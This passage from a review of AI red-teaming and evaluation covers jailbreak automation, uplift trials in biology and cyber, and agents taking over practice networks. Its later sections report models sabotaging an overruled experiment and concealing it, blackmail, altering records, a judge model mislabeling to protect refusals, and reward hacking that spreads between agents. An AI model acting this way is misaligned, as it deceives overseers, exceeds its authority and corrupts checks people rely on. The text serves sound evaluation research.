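Automated sessions also took far more attempts, averaging 472.5 compared with 8 for manual ones. Successful manual users took a median of 1.5 minutes, while successful automated users took 11.6, partly because people don't write programs for puzzles they can solve quickly by hand. Purely automated attacks succeeded more often (76.9%) than those that mixed both methods (63.1%). The researchers still recommend having people think of strategies and programs try the variations, but their figures do not show that this combination works best.

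OpenAI's GPT-Red did far better than people in 2026, but that comparison was also uneven. The three comparisons differ in the programs, the number of people and the effort each side could make, so they do not show whether programs or people are better in general. They suggest that automated attackers have improved quickly, and that results from 2025 are a poor guide to what such programs now miss.

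Automation has also made it easier to present an open-ended search as closer to emulation. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a Dreadnode agent that takes a goal in ordinary language, chooses among more than 45 attack methods and runs them. About 85% of its attacks on Meta's model Llama Scout succeeded, without anyone writing code. The system then matches its findings to entries in MITRE ATLAS and other frameworks. This helps a security team file the results, but an ATLAS label added after an attack is not evidence that a real attacker would have chosen that attack.

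### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies measured whether emulating a documented attacker finds more consequential failures than open-ended probing with the same budget. Feffer and colleagues varied how precisely they named the harm but did not limit the attacker to match a real one. Deng and colleagues gave the attacker an identity but not the resources that such an attacker would have. The test of MELON varied what the attacker knew, but it covered only one defense and counted successful attacks without assessing how much damage they would do.

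A direct experiment would give two groups of equally skilled testers the same system, the same harmful goal and the same budget. With the retailer's support agent, both groups would try to get customer records, but one would have to stay within the fraud gang's profile while the other could use any method. Researching and writing the profile would have to count against the first group's budget. The organizers would need to repeat the experiment on many systems, because a single severe failure, like failure C in the earlier example, could decide the result.

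Scoring would be the hardest part. Experts could estimate the expected loss from each failure without knowing which group had found it, but they would probably rely on the same reports of past attacks that the organizers used to write the profile. This would bias their ratings toward emulation. To avoid this, the organizers could use old versions of systems that criminals have since broken into, and recruit testers who have not read about the incidents. They could then check which group found the weaknesses that criminals later used.

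## Tests of dangerous capabilities that model a specific malicious user

Criminals may never use a weakness that a red team finds. For a chatbot to contribute to an attack, someone must try to use it for one, get past its safeguards, receive better help than they could have found elsewhere, and still carry out the attack. A jailbreak only gets them past the safeguards, and testers have to decide who the attacker is to learn about the other steps.

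### The chain from attempt to harm

A simple formula shows how these conditions combine. If N people try to misuse a model, the number of extra attacks that succeed because of it is roughly

N × g × (p₁ − p₀)

where g is the chance that a person gets past the safeguards, p₁ is their chance of success with the model's help, and p₀ is their chance with other sources. In an invented example, 100 people try, half of them get past the safeguards, and the model's help raises their chance of success from 2% to 3%. That makes 100 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5 extra attacks. Safeguards that stopped all but 5% of people would cut this to 0.05. But if the model is no better than a search engine, p₁ equals p₀ and even the easiest jailbreak adds nothing.

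The formula leaves out people who would not have tried without AI. Suppose the model's reputation raises the number of attempts from 100 to 150, and those who fail to get past the safeguards carry on with other sources. Then 3.75 attacks succeed, compared with 2 without the model, so there are 1.75 extra successful attacks instead of 0.5. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues for this reason that testers should study whether attackers would adopt a model and how much damage they could do with it. When the paper tested leading models as cybersecurity assistants, they usually complied with requests but gave only moderately accurate answers, so their compliance rate alone would have overstated their usefulness to an attacker.

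Jailbreak hunts and tests with a specified user cover different parts of the chain.

| What has to happen | What a jailbreak hunt shows | What a test with a specified user shows |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody tries | Nothing | Usually nothing, because the testers assume it |
| They get past the safeguards | How easily the testers manage it | Often nothing, because the testers switch the safeguards off |
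| The help beats other sources | Nothing | The difference from people who have only the internet, if there is a control group |
| They carry out the attack | Nothing, unless an agent does the damage itself | Success in a laboratory or on a practice network |

A model tested with its safeguards off is a fair stand-in for one that somebody has fully jailbroken. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the forbidden information the institute extracted with universal jailbreaks was almost as accurate as that from a similar model without safeguards. Testing without safeguards is a poor guide, however, to what a novice would get from a well-defended model, since AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop such a jailbreak.

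### Novices in a biology laboratory

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people an AI model, give others only the internet, and compare how well the two groups do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind with 153 people from the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

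Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. Their five tasks modeled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus common in gene therapy in place of a dangerous one. The researchers gave participants objectives but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

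The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, participants with near-complete attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row compares four people with five. Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant, and it is one of many comparisons the researchers made.

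AI may still have been useful. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Pooling the results from all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. AI seems to have helped people start the tasks and get further through them, but seldom to finish them.

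The participants' accounts fit this. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but made frequent mistakes in the DNA task, and a novice could not easily tell which answers were wrong. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, also starts from the idea that an untrained person often lacks skill more than knowledge.

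Hong and colleagues gave their novices an equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and did not ask anyone to combine the separate tasks into one project. In these respects, the novices' work was easier than a real attacker's. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, work with someone more experienced, and use a much better model than those of mid-2025. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case.

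### Why AISI's results look stronger

AISI also tested novices, and its results seem quite different. In one study, people without a scientific background wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those with only the internet (uncertainty range 2.8 to 7.9).

Part of the difference arises because odds compare successes with failures, so multiplying the odds by 4.7 multiplies the success rate by less than 4.7. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 would give a success rate of about 54%, which is 2.7 times as high.

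The larger difference is that AISI's novices had to produce a document, which language models are good at, while Hong and colleagues' novices had to keep cells alive. Both results can be true if AI removes most of the difficulty of planning but little of the difficulty of laboratory work. That would also explain why the AI group in the Boston trial got further through the steps but didn't finish more often. A test that stops at a written plan will therefore tend to overstate uplift for novices, though perhaps much less for people who already have the laboratory skills.

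AISI also reports that novices with AI have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures for these studies and does not mention a control group. Heavy users may have succeeded more often because they were more determined. In the Boston trial, heavier use did not clearly predict success at growing cells, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

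### Novices and cyberattacks

A cyberattack takes place entirely on computers, so an AI agent can do the work itself. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND grouped 157 people by skill level and gave half of them AI chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants then tried to complete three simulated attacks from start to finish.

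Most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions, and the researchers suggest that AI gave them some combination of basic skills and the motivation to continue. Motivation affects the risk of harm because a tool that keeps beginners from giving up increases the number of serious attempts.

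RAND left at least some safeguards on, unlike Hong and colleagues. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The measured uplift therefore depends partly on how well participants got around refusals, and a group that already had a jailbreak might have gained more.

The result was out of date within a month of publication. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, using models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Human participants had eight hours and mostly failed at the harder challenges. The researchers used plain requests that required no real knowledge of cybersecurity, and stepped in only when a process froze.

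This second study had no novices. RAND's staff played the part of one, much as an emulation team plays a criminal group, and people who have designed the challenges may find it hard to forget what they know. One model also built on progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. Still, almost nobody finished in eight hours in the earlier study, while an agent finished in one, and that gap is much too large for these flaws to explain. It reflects a change in the novice's job, from understanding advice and acting on it in 2025 to only installing a program and stating a goal by April 2026.

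### Testing the stages of an attack

A trial with people is slow and expensive, so developers more often test whether a model can perform the parts of an attack that would hold a human attacker back. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, set out how Google DeepMind chooses those parts:

1. Collect records of real attacks. The researchers examined more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's other intelligence on intrusions, and selected seven common types of attack, such as phishing and malicious software.
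2. Divide each type into stages, from studying the target to stealing or destroying data, and find the bottlenecks where attackers usually need the most time, money or expertise. The researchers used records of past intrusions and asked experts to estimate relative costs.
3. Give the model challenges that require the skills needed at those bottlenecks.
4. Estimate how much the model would reduce the attacker's costs at each stage.

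Like adversary emulation, the method uses real attack records, but it tests one skill at a time and does not imitate a particular group. It is useful because a model can be very good at something that was never difficult. If criminals can already write convincing phishing emails in ten minutes, a model that does it in ten seconds may change little for a single attack. The speed could still matter to a gang that wants to send a million different emails, so the researchers count speed and scale as a separate kind of uplift.

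Google DeepMind applied the method to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges that an outside company had kept private. It did best at avoiding detection (40%) and developing malware (30%), and worst at exploiting vulnerabilities (6.25%). Most cyber tests at the time focused on exploiting vulnerabilities, so they would have missed the areas where this model was most helpful. The scores are now out of date, and they probably understated the model's ability even then, because it could issue only 30 commands per challenge.

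Rodriguez and colleagues also want red teams to use their results in emulation. A team copying APT42, an Iranian espionage group, could combine the group's known methods with evidence about which stages of an attack take fewer resources with AI. The emulated attacker would then be somewhat ahead of the published record, which partly answers the complaint that emulation only repeats the past. However, the bottlenecks still come from attacks that people carried out with older tools, so this approach would miss an entirely new kind of attack that AI made practical.

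### Running whole attacks on practice networks

A model that can perform each stage of an attack separately may still fail to connect them. An agent with a 90% chance of completing each step of a ten-step attack will finish only about 35% of the time, unless it can recover from its mistakes. Researchers therefore also let agents attack emulated networks.

Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Adversary*, built a small company network and gave agents a foothold on one machine, from which they had to reach a protected file elsewhere on the network. In separate runs, the agent worked entirely by itself, wrote its own plan first, or followed a plan written by an expert. A second model checked each of the nine or ten steps against a fixed standard, so an agent that failed to reach the file could still earn partial credit.

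Agents with the expert's plan completed more steps, but failures were common in all three versions. The comparison suggests that an expert would benefit more from the agent than a novice would, because an expert could supply the missing plan. Many of the failures were mundane errors, such as badly formed commands, which better models should make less often.

AISI has built a series of practice networks and reports how often models take them over completely without human help. The results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The number of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

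| Practice network | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
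| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Zero Energy is harder and has stronger security controls. AISI also did not plant a route for the attacker to find, so the models had to discover paths that the designers had not intended. Testing this required open-ended probing rather than a script based on known attacks, because nobody had a script that worked.

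Thesis9 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. If a criminal group can get a model this capable without its safeguards, a profile that limits the group to a few hundred dollars no longer rules out a sophisticated intrusion, as it once would have. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards for the test. The simulation also had no security staff watching, and an error in its setup gave the model a head start.

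The lack of defenders may be the most serious limitation. A real intruder who attracts too much attention gets caught, but a model in AISI's earlier networks faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI and Sperisen et al. both say future tests need active defenses. Such tests would be more realistic but harder to interpret, because the results would depend on how good the defenders were.

### Scoring the request separately from the answer

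Most red teams have no laboratory or practice network, so they must judge from a conversation with a model how much it would have helped a malicious user. This is difficult in cybersecurity because defenders and criminals make many of the same requests. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, which red-teams models for their developers, deals with this problem.

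The graders give each conversation two scores. They first rate the request on a scale from plainly defensive to plainly malicious. They do this before reading the model's reply, because the request would look more suspicious next to a dangerous reply and less suspicious next to a harmless one. They then rate how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. For example, a working program scores higher than an explanation because the user no longer has to write the program and only has to choose a target.

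The two scores together determine how serious the finding is. A working scanner for security flaws counts as a medium problem if the user wanted to check their own code, and as a critical one if the user named a victim. Graders consider the whole conversation, so an attacker cannot hide a harmful tool by asking for it in three harmless-looking pieces. The team also writes four versions of a request on the same topic, from harmless to malicious. The model should become more cautious as the risk rises, but it also fails if it refuses the harmless version.

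This is a clear improvement on a simple attack success rate, which counts every compliant answer as a success and so would reward a model for refusing to help a hospital's security team. But the severity rule works best against attackers who reveal what they want. A competent criminal will learn not to name the victim, and the scanner will then count as a medium problem although it can do the same damage. A team that emulates such a criminal should score the answer by what the criminal could do with it, regardless of how the request looks.

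Scale AI calls its second score "capability uplift", but the score does not compare the model with other sources of help. That comparison matters because an attacker who can get the same program from an open model gains little from jailbreaking a closed one, unless the closed model's program works better. In September 2026, the company sent 1,849 prompts to six models and had an AI judge count answers that were both offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The most permissive model, whose weights are public, gave such an answer 44% of the time. All of the closed models stayed below 16%, and two of them stayed below 1%. The prompts were single messages, so the results do not show how the models would respond to a persistent user.

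### A well-funded group that retrains the model

Refusal rates are a poor measure of risk for a model with public weights, because attackers can remove its safeguards. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous the most capable attackers could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) models a group of attackers with expertise in machine learning, the ability to collect specialized data, and computing worth millions of dollars. The only limit it assumes is that the group could not build a comparable model from scratch.

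The researchers first retrained gpt-oss by rewarding it for complying with dangerous requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it noticeably less capable. They then trained it to be as good as possible at biology or at hacking, using specialized problems and access to a web browser or other tools. They compared the results with those of other open models and of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk.

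The retrained biology model was much better than the original on several tests, partly because it no longer refused. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse than o3 on the rest. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The hacking model hardly improved, because the original had not refused those tasks and mostly failed by managing its time and tools badly. Neither the hacking model nor o3 completed any of OpenAI's practice networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a little to what attackers could already do with other open models, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

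This test fixes the attacker's resources, as emulation does, but sets them near the top of the plausible range and leaves the method open. If a group with millions of dollars and OpenAI's training methods cannot make a model dangerous, weaker attackers, such as a lone novice, are unlikely to succeed. A success would be harder to interpret, because it would not show how many real groups could do the same.

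The result is reassuring only if the testers really reached the limit. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were small, that their tools were simple, and that they had not restored the dangerous biology texts OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. However, they also did not retrain the competing open models, so they probably underestimated those models and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. They also point out that comparing each release with the last can miss cumulative risk, since a series of open models could each add only a little risk but together add a great deal.

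A rich and expert group can retrain an open model and publish the result, as many people have already done with "uncensored" versions, and a novice who needs help in a laboratory can then download it. A threat model for an open release should therefore assume that the novice can use the best version anyone else has made.

### The user behind a risk threshold

Developers decide how strictly to guard a model based partly on whether it has crossed a threshold, and each threshold is defined for a particular kind of user. Under the OpenAI framework that Wallace and colleagues used in 2025, a model reached the "High" level in biology if it gave novices meaningful uplift in creating known biological threats. In cybersecurity, the same researchers expected most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to expand their operations. So although a trial with undergraduates would be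 a sensible test of the biology threshold, it would be a poor test of the danger in cybersecurity.

Even in biology, experts may be more important to test than novices. Experts start much closer to success, so a modest amount of help could be enough, and they can recognize a model's mistakes. Although there are far fewer experts, they could still account for more of the added risk. For example, if 1,000 novices each gain 0.01 percentage points in their chance of success, the expected result is 0.1 extra attacks, compared with 0.5 if ten experts each gain five percentage points. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes an early trial of GPT-4 that included both groups, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. The trial compared participants who had GPT-4 with those who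 had only the internet. It covered planning and information, so it did not test whether experts would do better in the laboratory.

A more general objection is that these tests measure a particular model at a particular time and may give no warning of a sudden jump in ability. AISI's results partly support this objection. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, but both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, and Sol's failures alone could not have shown how close the next model was to succeeding.

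Developers have two main replies. OpenAI described its GPT-4 trial as a possible "tripwire", meant to signal the need for caution and further testing. On this view, a test has to give a warning before a model becomes dangerous, but does not have to predict when that will happen. The other reply is to test the limits of a model's abilities before release, as Wallace and colleagues did, so that users are less likely to discover abilities the developer missed. They argue that doing badly on their cyber tests is strong evidence that a model lacks skills needed for an attack, although doing well does not prove that it is dangerous.

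Both replies are reasonable for existing models, but neither fully addresses the next model. A tripwire works only if some model trips it without already being dangerous, and there may be no such model if results jump from no successes to complete success. Measuring partial progress would help. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 never took over the whole network but completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, compared with 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview. Counting only takeovers would have missed that progress. Developers could also test versions of a model while it is still in training. Even between two versions that were both called Mythos Preview, the later one succeeded twice as often on The Last Ones and took over a network that the earlier one never had.

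## How tests look for misaligned behavior

The novice trials and practice networks assume that the adversary is a person who wants to do damage. When the only possible adversary is the model itself, testers don't have to play that role the way a team copying a fraud group does. But they still need a profile of the model to choose which situations to put it in.

### Writing a profile of the model

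Testers can start from theory. A system pursuing almost any goal would have some reason to avoid shutdown and to hide plans its developers would stop, so testers can look for both behaviors even in models that have never shown them. This reasoning assumes the system has stable goals, which current models may not have.

Companies have more experience with disloyal employees than with misaligned AI agents. An employee with access to a firm's email and code can leak secrets, sabotage work or blackmail a colleague, and an AI agent with the same access could do the same. *Agentic Misalignment Threat File* (Sluijs, 2026) uses this comparison to explain Anthropic's best-known study of misaligned agents, calling the models "insider threats". The comparison helps with listing what an agent could do, but not with predicting what would lead it to do so. Employees steal because they need money or hold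 a grudge, and nobody knows the equivalent for a model.

Testers can also work from past incidents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation organization METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. Twenty-five cases involve both. Like MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue can include only incidents that somebody noticed, so it will miss the most successful deceptions.

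Anthropic based one test on the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In a simplified simulation, the model got a task that it could complete only by carrying out a similar attack. None of the eight production models did so, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs. All eight were Anthropic models, so the result is weak evidence about the OpenAI models that carried out the real attack.

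### Models with planted flaws

A company that audits a model and finds nothing wrong can't tell whether the model has no problems or the audit missed them. Researchers address this by training a model to misbehave in a known way, then asking auditors who haven't been told what the misbehavior is to find it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an exercise of this kind. The researchers gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in how its training scored it, and trained it to conceal this. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026), three of the four teams found the objective. In another 2025 exercise, auditors had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of ability, and access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough.

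Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so Anthropic researchers built AI auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of these, which holds hundreds of conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 planted behaviors.

Sheshadri and colleagues tried this on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some of these behaviors, such as constant flattery, are obvious in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in certain circumstances. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. The researchers also trained every model not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior, succeeding if any guess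 described it.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Conversations generated by Petri | 30.9% |
| A tool that forces the model to begin its replies with many different phrases | 51.6% |
| A tool that makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A tool that makes the model continue plain text outside a chat | 58.0% |

The last three tools use a second AI to write varied prompts. Without the second AI, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator seldom used them well. Tools that inspect a model's internals helped with some models but never matched the best tools that only exchange text with the model.

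Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing program, uses an AI to turn short written instructions into simulated conversations with the model. Its standard instructions mostly describe opportunities for serious sabotage, and they seem to have narrowed the search. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as the others did, and half of them used those questions to pursue Petri's ideas, such as self-preservation. They detected one unexpected flaw, withholding information to protect animals, less often (in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 without Petri), but detected another, agreeing with users' mistakes, more often (in 41 runs, compared with 17).

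These percentages are a doubtful guide to how often an audit would catch a natural flaw. Averaged across tools, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest, depending only on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that retraining a model for one narrow behavior may leave traces that a flaw from ordinary training would not. They therefore vary the training methods and advise auditors to stay uncertain about which resembles reality. This is sensible, but natural flaws could still be harder to find than any of the planted ones. The scoring is also generous, because an investigator that made nine false accusations and one correct one got full credit, whereas a real company would have to investigate all ten.

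In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. To check for false alarms, they also included two versions without this training. Anthropic's internal version of Petri generated about 2,100 conversations per audit from some 700 instructions. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to review the results.

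The human auditor classified all five correctly, which random guessing would achieve one time in 32. He put the chance that each of the three saboteurs was trying to harm the company above 97%, and the chance for each of the other two below 50%. The automated audit alone flagged only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two saboteurs in individual conversations, but its overall report omitted this evidence, and their average scores looked normal among thousands of conversations with minor misbehavior. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

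The auditor knew he was looking for sabotage, which made his job easier than the investigator's in *AuditBench*. The saboteurs also hadn't been trained to hide from an audit. Treutlein and colleagues say so in their title and suggest trying subtler sabotage, concealment and awareness of tests next.

### Scenarios with a motive and an opportunity

Auditors who suspect a particular kind of misconduct can build a situation in which it would make sense. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes an influential series of such tests from 2025. In the first, Claude Sonnet 3.6 controlled a computer and handled all the email of a fictional company called Summit Bridge. In the blackmail scenarios, an impending shutdown gave the model a motive, and access to the company's email gave it the opportunity. Sluijs reports that the study covered 16 models and that the highest blackmail rate was 96 in 100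 runs.

A model's blackmail rate in a test scenario applies only when such a situation arises. If it arose in one in a million sessions, a model that resorted to blackmail in 96% of those cases would do so about once per million sessions. A model that did something just as harmful in 1% of ordinary sessions would be far more dangerous, although it would look much better in the test scenario.

In a follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. They used Petri to explore new scenarios and found new failures. In one scenario, a model is the main research agent on a project at an AI company. The project leader has overruled its objection to an experiment that would remove part of another model's ability to describe itself. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the experiment's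 data with zeros, so the training appeared to succeed but changed nothing. It reported a routine success and admitted what it had done only when the leader asked directly.

Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. Kimi K2.6 concealed interference once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Many of those ten blocked or altered the experiment without permission but told the team.

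Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results. They developed the scenario mainly by trying versions on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another model may have a low rate only because nobody searched for a version that would make it misbehave. The sample is also small, and a model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%. The researchers defend the method because a concrete case gives developers something to measure and fix, even if it can't show how common the problem is.

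Another scenario shows why testers should not define failure too narrowly. A company founder asks an agent to send investors a misleading notice and then alter records that would expose him. GPT-5.5 altered the records in 13 of 20 runs. In another run, it warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. A test that counted only help with the fraud as failure would have passed this run, but the agent again acted without authority and on private information, and it could have been wrong about the fraud.

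Large sets of scenarios usually depend on an AI judge, which can also misbehave. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label conversations in which Claude had refused an instruction on moral grounds. When the prompt said that the correct label would help train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases. The rate fell to 16.7% when the prompt said the correct label would have the opposite effect. Models from other companies made far fewer errors, but the conversations involved values that Claude models seem especially inclined to defend. A stricter definition of the labels cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, though the model then often declined to answer.

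### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Testers can avoid elaborate stories by studying reward hacking, in which a model passes the checks on a task while defeating the task's purpose. The model's motive is to finish the task, and its opportunity is a flaw in the checks. Reward hacking can also be easier to judge. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known loopholes into programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

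Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios resemble real work.

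Tests designed for something else can also reveal cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports it in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1%. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they called the cheating wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

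How much cheating researchers find depends on how closely they look. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. Earlier audits had found cheating in at most 3.4% of successful attempts. The models appeared to pass 41.5% of the tasks but honestly solved only 26.1%, so unnoticed cheating also distorts tests of dangerous capabilities.

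Explicit prohibitions and threats of failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more under some of the stricter instructions. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test's infrastructure, so a developer who tested only for web searches would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

A low rate of cheating may also not hold on harder tasks. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheated on its standard tasks cheated more on harder variants. It suggests that training suppresses cheating only when the model can still find an honest solution. If so, testers should include tasks that the model can't complete honestly.

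### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most of these tests examine one agent at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied what happens when agents can see each other's work, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break the rules by writing code just to pass the test.

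| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Alone | 7% |
| Alone, with a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| In a team, after seeing only honest work | 4% |
| In a team, after seeing a cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| In a team, after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

One sentence about how the system accepted work was enough to make cheating common even among agents working alone. Vaid thinks the agents treated acceptance as permission. When he changed only the label on a cheat, they copied it much more often if it was marked "accepted". But many also copied rejected cheats, which suggests that seeing a method that works also influenced them.

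Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, with one programmed to cheat in every round and no work marked as accepted. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating does not always spread. Warnings from honest agents cut the share of cheaters after three rounds from 30% to 12%.

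The results varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times after seeing an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another group found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. These differences between setups are another reason not to infer a model's general character from one scenario.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of his experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case in which nobody planted the cheat. The agents were writing mathematical proofs for an automatic checker. One discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which made an unproven conjecture trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library,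 where other agents found the trick, and the group had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Testing one agent without access to the library could have caught the first cheat but not its spread.

### Letting people and programs explore

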